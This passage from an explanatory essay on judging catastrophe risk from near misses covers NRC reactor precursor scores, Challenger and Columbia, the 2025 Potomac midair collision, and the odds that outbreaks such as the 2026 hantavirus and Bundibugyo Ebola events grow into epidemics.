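Adding up incident scores can also overstate the risk, as a hypothetical plant shows. Suppose one dangerous fault occurs each year, and two backups stand between it and a meltdown, each of which fails one time in 100. Over 10,000 years, the plant should expect one meltdown. The first backup stops about 9,900 of the faults, and each scores 1 in 10,000, for a total of 0.99. In about 99 more, the first backup fails and the second works, and each scores 1 in 100, for another 0.99. The scores add up to 1.98, about twice the expected number of meltdowns, because the method counts the same path to a meltdown once for each backup that could stop it. The NRC's higher bar for shutdowns removes many incidents in which the first backup works, which reduces the double counting but may not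 eliminate it.

The one-year limit on broken equipment, by contrast, makes the scores of long-lasting faults too low. Of the 90 precursors from 2009 to 2018 that involved broken or degraded equipment, 26% had existed for at least ten years before anyone found them. A fault that lasted ten years exposed the plant to about ten times the risk that its score shows. The NRC's index of total risk corrects for this by counting such a fault in every year that it existed, according to an earlier NRC annual report.

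The 21 incidents listed since the accident at Three Mile Island would be expected to produce about 0.11 meltdowns, which is consistent with none having occurred. The NRC lists no significant precursor after February 2002. It also reports that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal 2025 met the criteria for its annual report on abnormal occurrences, which covers significant precursors.

### Three Mile Island and its forerunners

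On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio after opening nine times in quick succession. The valve sits on the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. The NRC puts the chance of core damage from this incident at 1 in 1,000. Eighteen months later, the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there mistakenly thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling while coolant escaped through the valve.

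The reactor damaged in the Three Mile Island accident also had an earlier incident in April 1978, when valves on its steam lines failed to close at the right pressure after a shutdown. The reactor cooled and lost pressure so fast that emergency cooling started, and for about a minute the operators lost the water level reading in the pressurizer. The NRC scores this incident at 6 in 1,000. Different valves failed in the accident, so anyone searching the plant's own record for the same failure would have missed this incident. The Davis-Besse incident, at another company's plant, was more similar to the accident.

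Nobody had these scores at the time, because the program did not exist until after the accident. The NRC's list contains three later incidents in which a pressurizer relief valve stuck open:

- At Crystal River in Florida in February 1980, the crew had lost about 70% of one set of instruments. They decided that they knew too little to turn off the emergency cooling, and let it run until about 43,000 gallons of water had spilled into the containment building.
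- At Davis-Besse in June 1985, the crew closed a second valve to stop the leak, and got the backup water supply working after an operator had shut it off by mistake.
- At Turkey Point in Florida in December 1986, the crew also closed a second valve.

Including Three Mile Island, the list has five stuck valves and one meltdown, a forward rate of 1 in 5. The NRC's scores for the four harmless cases range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The observed rate is probably much too high, because the list leaves out stuck valves that scored below 1 in 1,000 and includes only five cases. Crews also responded differently after the accident, which had taught operators not to cut back emergency cooling because of a doubtful reading. The crew at Crystal River faced that choice less than a year later. A forward rate calculated from incidents before the accident would therefore not have described plants after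 it.

The Davis-Besse plant had seven of the 49 significant precursors, three of them between September and December 1977, when it was new. If the 49 incidents had fallen at random on the country's reactors, the chance that any reactor would have had seven would be below 1 in 1,000. As with the mines that had many roof falls, some plants were more dangerous than others, and repeated precursors helped to identify them.

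The last of the seven, also the last on the NRC's list, was at the Davis-Besse plant. In February 2002, workers there found cracks in the nozzles that carry the control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking coolant had corroded a hole in the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water inside. The analysts also found that debris could have clogged the emergency cooling system's water intake and damaged its pumps, so the system might have failed if the lid had burst. They scored the combination at 6 in 1,000.

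None of those faults had caused an emergency. The plant was in serious danger while it appeared to be running normally, much as BP's Texas City refinery had a record low injury rate just before it exploded. A search for broken safeguards could find the danger that a count of alarms and shutdowns would have missed.

### Does safety analysis match the world's record?

The plant models behind the scores come from probabilistic safety assessment, a method engineers also use to estimate how often a reactor will suffer core damage. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2018) compares the most pessimistic of the usual estimates with the world's accidents. That estimate is one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The world's reactors had run for 10,000 to 15,000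 reactor-years, so about one event would be expected. There had been three accidents with core damage (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), or five if each of the three damaged reactors at Fukushima counts separately.

Three accidents when about one was expected could be due to chance. If the expected number is between 1 and 1.5, three or more will happen 8% to 19% of the time. The three Fukushima reactors should count as one accident here, because the same tsunami disabled them all.

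Large releases of radioactive material are a harder test of the engineers' estimates. The same studies put these at one per 100,000 reactor-years at most, which predicts 0.1 to 0.15 releases. There have been two, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the chance of two or more at that rate is 1% or less. However, the estimates are for light-water reactors, the most common type, and Chernobyl was a different design. Without Chernobyl, there has been one large release, and the chance of at least one is 10% to 14%, which is unusual but only weak evidence against the estimates. Sornette and colleagues themselves call conclusions from such small numbers unreliable.

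*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports how specialists in safety assessment respond to such comparisons. They consider the method sound, but say that many studies apply it only to faults that start inside a plant during normal operation, so the results were never estimates of the total risk. By this account, the results are incomplete as estimates of how likely a meltdown is, because they leave out earthquakes and floods.

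Gaps in the NRC's own models have lasted for years. Analysts began including earthquakes in the scores for all broken equipment only in 2018, and high winds in 2020. As of 2024, most of the plant models still did not include fires or floods inside the plant, so analysts judged those risks case by case using other studies. Analysts do score the effects of fires that actually happen, and a fire caused the incident with the highest score on the NRC's list. The gap affects the scoring of faults that cause no immediate trouble, such as a broken pump that the plant would need if a fire started.

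### Fukushima's share of the losses

The NRC's scores stop at core damage, so they don't distinguish between a melted core that stays inside the building, as almost all of the core did at Three Mile Island, and one that forces a region to evacuate. To study that difference, Wheatley and colleagues collected 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 at nuclear facilities of all kinds, including mines and fuel factories, and during transport. An accident qualified if it killed someone or caused at least $50,000 in property damage. They estimated each accident's cost in dollars, covering property damage, cleanup, evacuation, lost output and legal claims, and added $6 million for each death.

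Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the total damage. Without it, the historical average cost of a nuclear accident falls by more than half.

Losses from accidents since 1980 that cost at least $20 million follow a Pareto distribution with α of about 0.55, so an accident ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times as rare. Because α is below 1, the distribution has no finite average, and the historical average keeps jumping as larger accidents occur. Wheatley and colleagues also found signs that the largest accidents were even larger than expected under this distribution.

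Accidents costing over $20 million became rarer from the 1970s on. By 2015 the rate was two or three per 1,000 plants a year, or about one a year worldwide. Their median cost also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail of the cost distribution became heavier, meaning that extremely costly accidents made up a larger share. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that safety improvements after Three Mile Island suppressed small accidents more than large ones. They also think the industry began to report more small accidents, which by itself would lower the median.

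Their model gave even odds of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 years, one like Chernobyl within 27 years and one like Fukushima within 50. The first period has ended without such an accident, but the model gave that outcome a 50% chance, so it is almost no evidence for or against the model. The other two forecasts will take decades to check.

Sornette and colleagues analyzed 99 accidents from an earlier version of the data and found that the accident rate fell by roughly 70% after Chernobyl, while the distribution of damage stayed the same. This suggests that the industry became much better at preventing incidents but no better at stopping them from growing into catastrophes. In the larger dataset, the distribution has also been stable since 1980.

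### A model of incidents that grow

Sornette and colleagues propose a simple model of how this could happen. An incident starts with some initial damage. After that, and after each later step, it continues to another step with probability β and otherwise stops. Each further step causes Λ times as much new damage as the one before. The chance of at least *n* further steps is βⁿ.

If Λ is greater than 1, the damage after *n* steps grows roughly as Λⁿ. Damage *x* times as large as the initial damage therefore takes about ln *x* ÷ ln Λ steps, and the chance of getting that far is

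β^(ln *x* ÷ ln Λ) = *x*^(−μ), where μ = ln(1/β) ÷ ln Λ

This is a Pareto distribution with μ in place of α. The tail is heavy because the damage grows steadily with each step while the chance of continuing shrinks steadily. If Λ is less than 1, each step does less damage than the one before, and very large losses don't occur. A small change in Λ near 1 can therefore move a plant from a safe regime to a dangerous one, so the paper calls any classification of plants into safety regimes unstable.

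Safety analysis implies a β of about 90%, and the historical record implies about 95%. The difference compounds with each step, so over 20 steps, 12% of incidents would continue to the end at 90%, compared with 36% at 95%.

The effect on the largest losses is much greater. The 99 accidents have a μ of about 0.7, so if β is 95%, damage grows by about 7.6% per step. At that growth rate, about 1 incident in 126 would reach 1,000 times the initial damage. If β were 90% with the same growth, only about 1 in 20,000 would. This gap of about 160-fold is close to the roughly hundredfold shortfall that Sornette and colleagues found when they compared an engineering estimate with actual accidents costing more than $1 billion. The estimate dates from the 1970s, and specialists already accepted that it might understate extreme accidents.

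The model does not literally describe a reactor. A plant has only a handful of safety barriers, while a 1,000-fold increase in damage at 7.6% per step would take 94 steps. Nobody has counted how many incidents continue from one step to the next. The values of β are inferred from the shape of the loss curves, and other mechanisms can produce the same shape. But wherever harm can grow in stages, a modest error in the estimated chance of passing each stage becomes a very large error in the estimated chance of a catastrophe.

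## What does a survived close call tell you?

The NRC scores a reactor incident by how badly it could have ended, while most people judge a close call by its safe outcome. An estimate of the risk has to account for both, because the safe outcome is evidence of safety and coming close to disaster is evidence of danger.

### How far a clean record should lower the estimate

Suppose you think an activity ends in disaster 1 time in 100, and you hold that view as firmly as if you had watched 100 tries and seen one disaster. You then watch 100 more tries, and all of them end safely. Your evidence now amounts to one disaster in 200 tries, so your estimate should halve to 1 in 200. In general, a starting belief worth *a* disasters in *b* tries becomes, after *n* safe outcomes:

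estimate = *a* ÷ (*b* + *n*)

A single safe outcome lowers the estimated risk only from 1 in 100 to 1 in 101. The estimate keeps falling as safe outcomes accumulate, but it never reaches zero. After 900 safe tries, it would be 1 in 1,000.

The drop also depends on how firm the starting belief was. Someone whose estimate of 1 in 100 rests on the equivalent of 10 disasters in 1,000 tries should lower it only to 1 in 110 after 100 safe outcomes. Someone whose 1 in 100 is a vague hunch, equivalent to a tenth of a disaster in 10 tries, should lower it to 1 in 1,100 after the same record, a tenth of the first person's estimate.

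The formula assumes that every try is equally dangerous. If the danger grows by a constant percentage with each try, so that it is *k* times as high after 100 tries as at the start, the estimate for the next try after 100 safe outcomes is:

*k* ÷ (100 + 100 × (*k* − 1) ÷ ln *k*)

If the danger has doubled, the estimate is 1 in 122 instead of 1 in 200. If it has grown about 2.7 times, the growth cancels the effect of the good record and the estimate stays at 1 in 100. If it has quadrupled, the estimate rises to 1 in 79 even though nothing has gone wrong. In practice nobody knows *k*, but anyone who suspects that conditions are getting worse should give old successes less weight.

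### Counting the close calls too

So far each try has been either a disaster or a success, and a close call has counted as a plain success. But a close call is also evidence about how often the activity reaches the brink:

chance of disaster per try = close calls per try × forward rate

Suppose your starting evidence is equivalent to one close call in 100 tries and one disaster in 10 close calls, which puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 per try. You then watch 100 more tries, and none ends in disaster. Your new estimate of that chance depends on how many of those 100 tries were close calls.

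| Close calls in 100 new tries | Estimated close calls per try | Estimated forward rate | Estimated disasters per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 10 | 1 in 18 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 364 |
| 50 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 235 |

Surviving ten close calls halves your estimate of the forward rate, the chance that a close call becomes a disaster. But your estimate of the chance of disaster per try nearly triples, because close calls turned out to be far more common than you thought. If you had expected about ten close calls, the same record would have been mildly reassuring.

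Sandman (2014), a consultant on risk communication, describes a disagreement between safety professionals and everyone else about what near misses mean. Safety professionals think they know roughly how many near misses there are for each accident and believe the number is low, so they see more near misses as a sign of more danger. Most other people don't know the ratio, so they treat each harmless near miss as evidence that near misses rarely lead to accidents.

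In the example above, a professional who is certain that the forward rate is 1 in 10 would raise the estimated chance of disaster per try from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 182 after ten close calls. A worker who updates only the forward rate would lower the estimate to 1 in 2,000. Sandman considers both responses rational, given what each person knows. The worker's response is less rational than Sandman allows, because it ignores how often the close calls happened. The professional may also be wrong if the 1 in 10 rate came from studying accidents. Sandman offers the account as a hypothesis and had found no study that tested it.

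Sandman also describes two opposite versions of the gambler's fallacy. Safety professionals tend to think a run of near misses makes an accident "overdue", while other people may expect the run to continue. Neither belief follows mathematically, because a run of safe outcomes changes only what the observer knows about the odds.

A clean record can also mislead when the hazard changes. Nurses often breach infection-control rules without anyone getting infected, and Sandman thinks many conclude that lapses are usually harmless. In 2014, two nurses in Dallas caught Ebola while treating a patient. Years of harmless lapses with ordinary infections were little evidence about the risk of a lapse with Ebola, which is much higher.

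### Experiments on near misses

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested how people respond to near misses in which only chance prevented a disaster. They asked about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. The participants had varying levels of expertise with such hazards.

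The same pattern appeared across these groups and settings. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger the next time and took more risk. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. The researchers call the first reading "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". When a hurricane weakens just before reaching a city, for example, residents can conclude that the city copes well with hurricanes or that it was lucky.

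Near misses made professional risk experts as well as members of the public less cautious in the same team's 2011 studies of flooding and hurricanes, according to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*.

In a later experiment, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) presented participants with a hurricane threat. Some learned of an earlier near miss that had done no harm, some of one with obvious bad consequences, and some of neither. The group that heard about the harmless near miss was the least likely to take protective measures.

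Sandman reads the research by Tinsley and colleagues as showing that an alarming ("vulnerable") near miss leaves people only about as cautious as if they had heard of none. This is weaker than the claim by Tinsley and colleagues that such near misses encourage more precautions, unless they mean more than people take after hearing a reassuring version. The evidence that reassuring near misses make people careless is stronger than the evidence that alarming ones make them careful.

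The researchers don't think the participants were simply updating sensibly on good outcomes. A Bayesian who became less cautious would do so because their estimate of the hazard's probability had fallen. In *Close encounters*, Dillon writes that near misses seem to change how dangerous a hazard feels without changing people's judgment of how likely it is. The 2015 experiment points the same way. People who heard about the harmless near miss were more optimistic in general, which helped to explain why they took fewer precautions, but their appetite for risk was the same as everyone else's.

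These experiments used written scenarios, and people may decide differently in real evacuations. In 1996, many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dillon cites a study by Dow and Cutter, who looked for a "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. They found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions. People who evacuate and find their homes intact may also learn a different lesson than people who stay and survive.

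How people interpret a near miss may also affect whether they report it. Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Resilience vs. vulnerability*, found that radiation oncology staff were more likely to report some near misses than others. If they tend to leave out the reassuring ones, the recorded forward rate will be too high.

### Foam and O-rings on the Space Shuttle

Organizations can make the same mistake as individuals. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that managers fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. NASA treated near misses in a similar way for years before it lost two space shuttles.

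Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On several early flights the gas damaged the seals without destroying the shuttle. NASA engineers and managers decided that the damage was acceptable and treated further damage as evidence that the design was performing as expected. As the damage got worse, they widened the range they considered normal. In January 1986 a joint failed during an unusually cold launch, and Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

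Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the decision to launch Challenger, describes how a deviation that people repeat without catastrophe becomes the norm. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, covers her argument that this process helped cause both the Challenger and Columbia disasters.

The 24 successful flights before the Challenger disaster were weak evidence of safety. They were enough to lower an initial estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of disaster per flight only to 1 in 124, and even that assumes conditions stayed the same. But the damage to the seals had been getting worse, and the last launch was much colder than the earlier ones. The flights with damaged seals also showed that hot gas was reaching a part it should never have touched, so counting them as close calls should have raised the estimate.

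Columbia had a much longer record behind it. Shuttles had landed safely 111 times, with an average of more than 100 debris strikes per mission, according to a Department of Energy presentation on lessons from the accident. NASA classed most of these more than 11,000 strikes as minor maintenance matters. The presentation sums up the attitude as "it's just foam". In January 2003 a large piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing when the shuttle returned on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

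The forward rate was less than 1 in 11,000 per foam strike and 1 in 112 per mission that reached orbit. The per-strike rate makes the foam look harmless because it mixes tiny chips with pieces large enough to break a wing. Two missions before Columbia's last flight, a piece of foam from the same part of the tank missed the wing and damaged a booster. Large pieces had come off that spot only a handful of times, so their forward rate was much higher than 1 in 11,000 and much harder to estimate.

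We know only in hindsight that this strike, out of more than 11,000, was the fatal one. But some engineers noticed it was unusual while the crew was still in orbit. According to a case study by NASA (2013), engineers at the contractor United Space Alliance classed it as "out-of-family", meaning it fell outside past experience and was more worrying than earlier strikes. Analysts asked for better images, and one manager agreed to pursue a request for military ones. No senior leader felt a need to investigate the damage, according to the Department of Energy's presentation.

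The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) criticized a "pattern of acceptance" in which NASA tolerated foam problems without enough engineering justification. NASA could have looked for that justification at any time, for example by firing foam at a wing panel. Another safe landing could not show how large a piece of foam the wing would survive.

### The encounters near Washington

NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives counts of close encounters at several distances before the January 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport. Some counts stop at the end of December 2024, so the table below adds an average month's encounters to extend them to the collision. The two rows for the river routes use radar data from January 2018 to February 2025.

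| Close approach | Encounters up to the collision, roughly | Collisions per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,600 | 1 in 15,600 |
| Within 1,000 feet, helicopter on one of two river routes | 4,070 | 1 in 4,070 |
| Within 500 feet, helicopter on one of two river routes | 350 | 1 in 350 |
| Within 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | 215 | 1 in 215 |
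| Within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 87 | 1 in 87 |

All these rates are very uncertain because they are based on only one collision. The 95% range for the top row runs from about 1 in 2,800 to 1 in 600,000, and for the bottom row from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 3,400. The rates are probably also too high for other airports, since Washington was chosen in hindsight, after the collision there.

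The bottom row also doesn't show how many of the 86 crews escaped by luck. The radar data don't indicate whether pilots could see each other and were keeping apart by eye, which was routine near the airport. If they were, many of these encounters were never close to disaster. Others may have ended safely only because the helicopter happened to be a little lower or a few seconds later.

An analyst with the counts at the end of 2024 could still have seen a problem. The formula by Quigley and colleagues for cases with no disasters, 2/(5*n), gives one collision per 38,000 of the widest encounters. At 390 encounters a month, that means a collision about every eight years. Including earlier years without a collision would have lengthened that interval, but even one collision in 30 years would be a terrible record for a single airport. A very low forward rate per encounter was therefore not reassuring.

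The analyst would first have had to pick out these encounters, which was harder than it looks in hindsight. Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots filed 16,116 reports related to the airport through one voluntary program, and 85 of them (0.5%) concerned close calls between airplanes and helicopters. Air traffic controllers filed 172,518 mandatory reports over 11 years, and 90 of them (0.05%) concerned such close calls.

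Comparing airports might not have helped either. Pilots near Washington received cockpit alerts instructing them to avoid a collision 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But that measure leaves out encounters as low as the fatal one.

Other evidence did not depend on knowing about the collision. In May 2013, a near miss between an airplane and a military helicopter led controllers to form a working group on helicopters. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, reports that the group's proposals for making the river route safer were not adopted. The FAA also required annual reviews of helicopter routes, but NTSB investigators found no evidence that anyone had done them at Washington. The NTSB's probable cause finding includes the failures to review the routes and to act on recommendations.

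Three Army pilots told investigators they had assumed that staying at or below the routes' published altitudes would keep them clear of airliners. The FAA had not designed the routes to do that. Each uneventful flight was consistent with the pilots' belief, but it was equally consistent with an unsafe route that Army aircraft and airliners usually passed through at different times.

The route's layout was much stronger evidence than the safe flights. A helicopter at the 200-foot limit over the river's east bank would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal approach to runway 33, and the gap shrank if the helicopter strayed toward the middle of the river. Anyone could have calculated the 75-foot gap from the route chart and the angle of the runway's approach path, even with no near misses on record. In radar data from January 2024 to January 2025, 49% of the helicopter flights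 through that stretch went above the limit at least once. The two aircraft collided about 78 feet above the limit.

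## How often does a small outbreak become an epidemic?

A small outbreak can escalate without any further mistake or coincidence, because an infection can cause more infections. Two aircraft that narrowly miss each other, by contrast, are out of danger a minute later. Health agencies look for outbreaks while they are small and record how many of the warning signs they collect turn out to be real.

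### From rumor to verified event

Many countries supplement doctors' regular reports with event-based surveillance, in which staff collect news stories, social media posts, phone calls and rumors that might point to an outbreak, then check the worrying ones. Nigeria set up such a system in 2016. Its software searches the web for words related to 41 diseases, including slang and pidgin terms, and a call center takes messages from the public and health workers.

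*Evaluation of National Event-Based Surveillance, Nigeria, 2016–2018* (Beebeejaun, Elston and colleagues, 2021) reviews ten months of the surveillance system's records. The system collected 43,631 raw signals. Staff passed 138 of them to senior officers for investigation and recorded 63 as verified events, including 25 outbreaks of Lassa fever and 13 of cholera.

*Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) counts what South Korea's disease control agency found between June and October 2023 when it screened news from around the world for threats to the country. *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations* (Baertlein, Dubad and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in the Somali region of Ethiopia in which the charity Médecins Sans Frontières trained local people to report illness among herders.

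| System | Items collected | Passed the first check | Verified events | Items per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, 10 months | 43,631 | 138 | 63 | 693 |
| South Korea, 5 months | 99,945 | 2,844 | 425 | 235 |
| Somali region of Ethiopia, 2 years | 1,010 | 265 | 168 | 6 |

The last column mostly reflects how each system gathers its information. The Ethiopian informants had agreed in advance on what to report, while almost all of Nigeria's signals were web pages. The same difference appears within Nigeria's system. Its call center logged only 92 relevant messages in 20 months but supplied 61 of the 138 signals that staff passed on in ten months. The web software supplied 60, from more than 43,000 pages. The logs are patchy, but a call was clearly hundreds of times more likely than a web page to be worth investigating.

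Nigeria's figure of 693 signals per event is also uncertain, partly because many web pages covered the same story. Beebeejaun and colleagues grouped signals about the same disease in the same state within two days, which reduced 69,722 web signals from 20 months to about 4,571 clusters, or about 15 pages per cluster. At that rate, there were about 45 clusters per verified event. Staff also recorded a follow-up for only 72 of the 138 signals they passed on, and verified 63 of those 72. If the other 66 were equally reliable, there were about 121 events in total.

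Press coverage also grows with an outbreak. The Nigerian system collected 4 signals about monkeypox in September 2017 and 3,034 in October, during an outbreak. Most of those signals resulted from the outbreak, so they could not have warned anyone about it. Larger outbreaks add more signals to the denominator, so the worst outbreaks can make the forward rate per signal look lowest.

The South Korean count has similar problems. It includes repeated updates on continuing outbreaks, and dengue fever alone accounts for 111 of the 425 events. But the screening found some outbreaks early. The World Health Organization (WHO) posted about 20 events for governments or the public in those months. South Korean staff had found eight of them on their own, an average of 20 days before WHO posted them. They learned of seven from WHO and did not class the other five as events.

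### From event to international emergency

WHO's Western Pacific office, whose region includes China, Japan and Australia, has kept a log of health events since 2008. *Regional event-based surveillance in WHO's Western Pacific Region* (Lowbridge, Chiew and colleagues, 2020) covers the 2,396 events logged in the nine years to June 2017 and gives more detail on the 218 from 2015. Governments handled 131 of these 218 (60%) without WHO's support, and WHO's country offices helped with 65. WHO's regional office or headquarters supported the other 22 (about 10%), a few of them only because WHO had no office in the country.

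The most serious step WHO can take is to declare a public health emergency of international concern. It has done so nine times since governments gave it that power in the 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations.

| Declared | Emergency | First reports |
|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | H1N1 "swine flu" | Spring 2009 |
| May 2014 | Spread of wild polio | Long-standing |
| August 2014 | Ebola in West Africa | March 2014 |
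| February 2016 | Birth defects linked to Zika virus | 2015 |
| July 2019 | Ebola in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) | August 2018 |
| January 2020 | COVID-19 | December 2019 |
| July 2022 | Mpox, worldwide | May 2022 |
| August 2024 | Mpox, spreading from the DRC | Surge from 2023 |
| May 2026 | Bundibugyo Ebola in the DRC and Uganda | May 2026 |

There have been nine emergencies since the rules took effect in 2007, or roughly one every two years. The share of events that become emergencies depends on which log supplies the count of events. At the pace in their logs, Nigeria verifies about 150 events in two years, the Western Pacific office records about 530 and South Korea about 2,000, so the rate would be 1 in 150, 1 in 530 or 1 in 2,000.

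These figures mean little, because most of the emergencies happened outside the places the events came from. Nigeria's system covers only Nigeria, where none of the nine emergencies began. South Korea's system covers the world but records only events that might matter to South Korea. The Western Pacific log also includes 653 disasters and other events, such as typhoons, that could not have become epidemics.

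WHO's leaders also consider more than an outbreak's size when they decide whether to declare an emergency. They declared one for polio when there were few cases because its spread threatened a campaign to eradicate the disease, but they have not declared one for large dengue outbreaks. The delay between the first reports and the declaration varies too. It was a month for COVID-19 and nearly a year for Ebola in the eastern DRC, so a study that counted only declarations made within three months would have recorded the Ebola outbreak as one that did not escalate.

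The better method is to follow one log forward and count how many of its events became emergencies. None of the four emergencies declared during the Western Pacific count began in that region, so the rate was zero, with an upper limit of about 1 in 800 by the 3/*n* rule. Two and a half years after the count ended, China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan that turned out to be COVID-19. If the office kept logging 266 events a year, that made one emergency in roughly 3,100 events since the count began. This rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single case and, as at Washington's airport, the count had stopped before the disaster.

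Even a rate as low as 1 in 3,100 can justify a lot of screening, because a single emergency can kill millions. COVID-19 has killed more than seven million people by official counts, while the other eight emergencies together have probably killed well under a million.

### Why most chains of infection die out

Epidemiologists measure a disease's spread with R, the average number of people each case infects. If R is below 1, each round of infections is smaller on average than the one before, and the outbreak ends. A single case then leads to an average of 1 + R + R² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R) cases, including the first. At an R of 0.7, that is 3.3 cases.

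If R is above 1, an outbreak can keep growing until people's behavior, control measures or immunity bring R down. But it can die out by luck while it is small, and the chance of that depends on how unevenly the infection spreads. The usual measure of unevenness is the dispersion, *k*. In the standard model, the number of people a case infects follows a negative binomial distribution with an average of R and a variance of R + R²/*k*, so the smaller *k* is, the more of the spread comes from a few people.

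Suppose R is 1.5. If everyone is equally infectious, *k* is infinitely large and about 22% of cases infect nobody, by chance alone. If *k* is 0.16, close to the value that epidemiologists estimated for SARS in Singapore in 2003, about 69% of cases infect nobody and a few infect many people.

Let *q* be the chance that a chain of infections starting from one case dies out. If that case infects *j* people, all *j* of the new chains must die out too, which has a chance of *q* to the power *j*. Averaging this over the possible values of *j* gives

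*q* = (1 + R(1 − *q*)/*k*)^(−*k*)

When spread is even, the equation becomes *q* = e^(−R(1 − *q*)). It always has the solution *q* = 1, but when R is above 1 it also has a smaller solution, which is the chance of dying out. You can find it by putting a guess such as 0.5 into the right-hand side, then putting each result back in until it stops changing. With R at 1.5, this gives 0.42 for even spread and 0.90 for a *k* of 0.16. One case therefore starts a large outbreak about 58% of the time if spread is even and about 10% of the time if it is very uneven, although the average case infects 1.5 people in both.

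If several people are infectious at once, the outbreak ends only if every chain dies out. The chance of a large outbreak from *m* cases is 1 − *q*ᵐ, where *q* is the chance that the chain from a single case dies out.

| People infectious now | Even spread | *k* = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 10% |
| 3 | 93% | 27% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 66% |
| 30 | Nearly 100% | 96% |

When a disease spreads unevenly, an outbreak becomes much more dangerous as it grows from one case to 30, so an alert at 30 cases is a much more serious warning than an alert at three. The risk depends on how many people are infectious now, including undetected cases. Ten cases that have all recovered or died in isolation pose no further risk.

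With a *k* of 0.16, a case known to have infected at least one other person starts a large outbreak about 32% of the time, compared with 10% for a case about which nothing more is known. This is a good reason for surveillance systems to prioritize clusters.

In the model, harmless introductions are also weak evidence of safety, because nine in ten introductions of a disease that spreads as SARS did would die out. The chance that every introduction died out would fall to the usual 5% significance threshold only after about 28 of them.

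The calculation assumes that R stays constant, but control measures are meant to lower it. If health workers isolate a share *c* of cases before they infect anyone, R falls to R × (1 − *c*), which is below 1 once *c* exceeds 1 − 1/R. At an R of 1.5, isolating more than a third of cases is enough. CDC, the US public health agency, varied this share in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*. Two outbreaks in 2026 show how much it matters.

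### Hantavirus on a cruise ship

In April 2026, passengers on the cruise ship MV Hondius began to fall ill with Andes virus. Rodents carry this and other hantaviruses, but Andes is the only one known to spread from person to person. According to *Modeling the Impact of Exposed Cases in a Hantavirus Outbreak* (2026), recorded cases on board rose slowly in early April and then in steps late in the month. People later had to stay in their cabins, and in May passengers disembarked in protective gear in Tenerife, Spain.

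Nobody could tell from the first few cases whether the outbreak would end by itself. *Cruise Ship-Associated Andes Virus Cluster aboard MV Hondius, 2026* (2026) compared scenarios with an R of 0.70 and an R of 2.12, both based on earlier research on the virus. At 0.70, an outbreak always dies out. At 2.12, the equation above gives a single case an 83% chance of starting a large outbreak if spread is even.

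The cruise ship hantavirus outbreak ended small, with 13 cases and three deaths according to *The hantavirus outbreak is over, WHO declares* (Turner, 2026), while *WHO declares cruise ship-linked hantavirus outbreak over* (South China Morning Post, 2026) gives at least 12 cases. WHO declared it over on July 2, with no new cases since May 25 (ABC News, *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship over after last contact completes quarantine*, 2026). The WHO chief, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the last person under quarantine had tested negative and gone home that day (Yang, *WHO chief says cruise ship-linked hantavirus outbreak 'over'*, 2026).

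The virus may have been dangerous despite the small total. If one infected person had boarded, R had stayed at 0.70, and all cases had been equally infectious, the outbreak would have reached 13 cases only about 5% of the time. This suggests that either several people were already infected when they boarded, one person infected many others, or R was higher until the quarantine reduced it. The last explanation is easier to believe on a ship, because the operator has a list of everyone aboard and can keep them apart.

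### Ebola in the DRC

Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus, has no licensed vaccine or treatment. Its first two outbreaks, in Uganda in 2007 and the DRC in 2012, each ended with fewer than 200 cases. In 2026 the virus caused the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record, after the one in West Africa.

Akem and Oben (2026) reconstruct the official timeline of the DRC's outbreak in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*. The first known patient, a health worker, developed symptoms on April 24. On May 5, WHO learned of an unknown illness that was killing people in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Ituri province. On May 14, a laboratory in Kinshasa found an Ebola virus in eight of 13 samples. The government declared the outbreak the next day, and WHO declared an international emergency on May 17.

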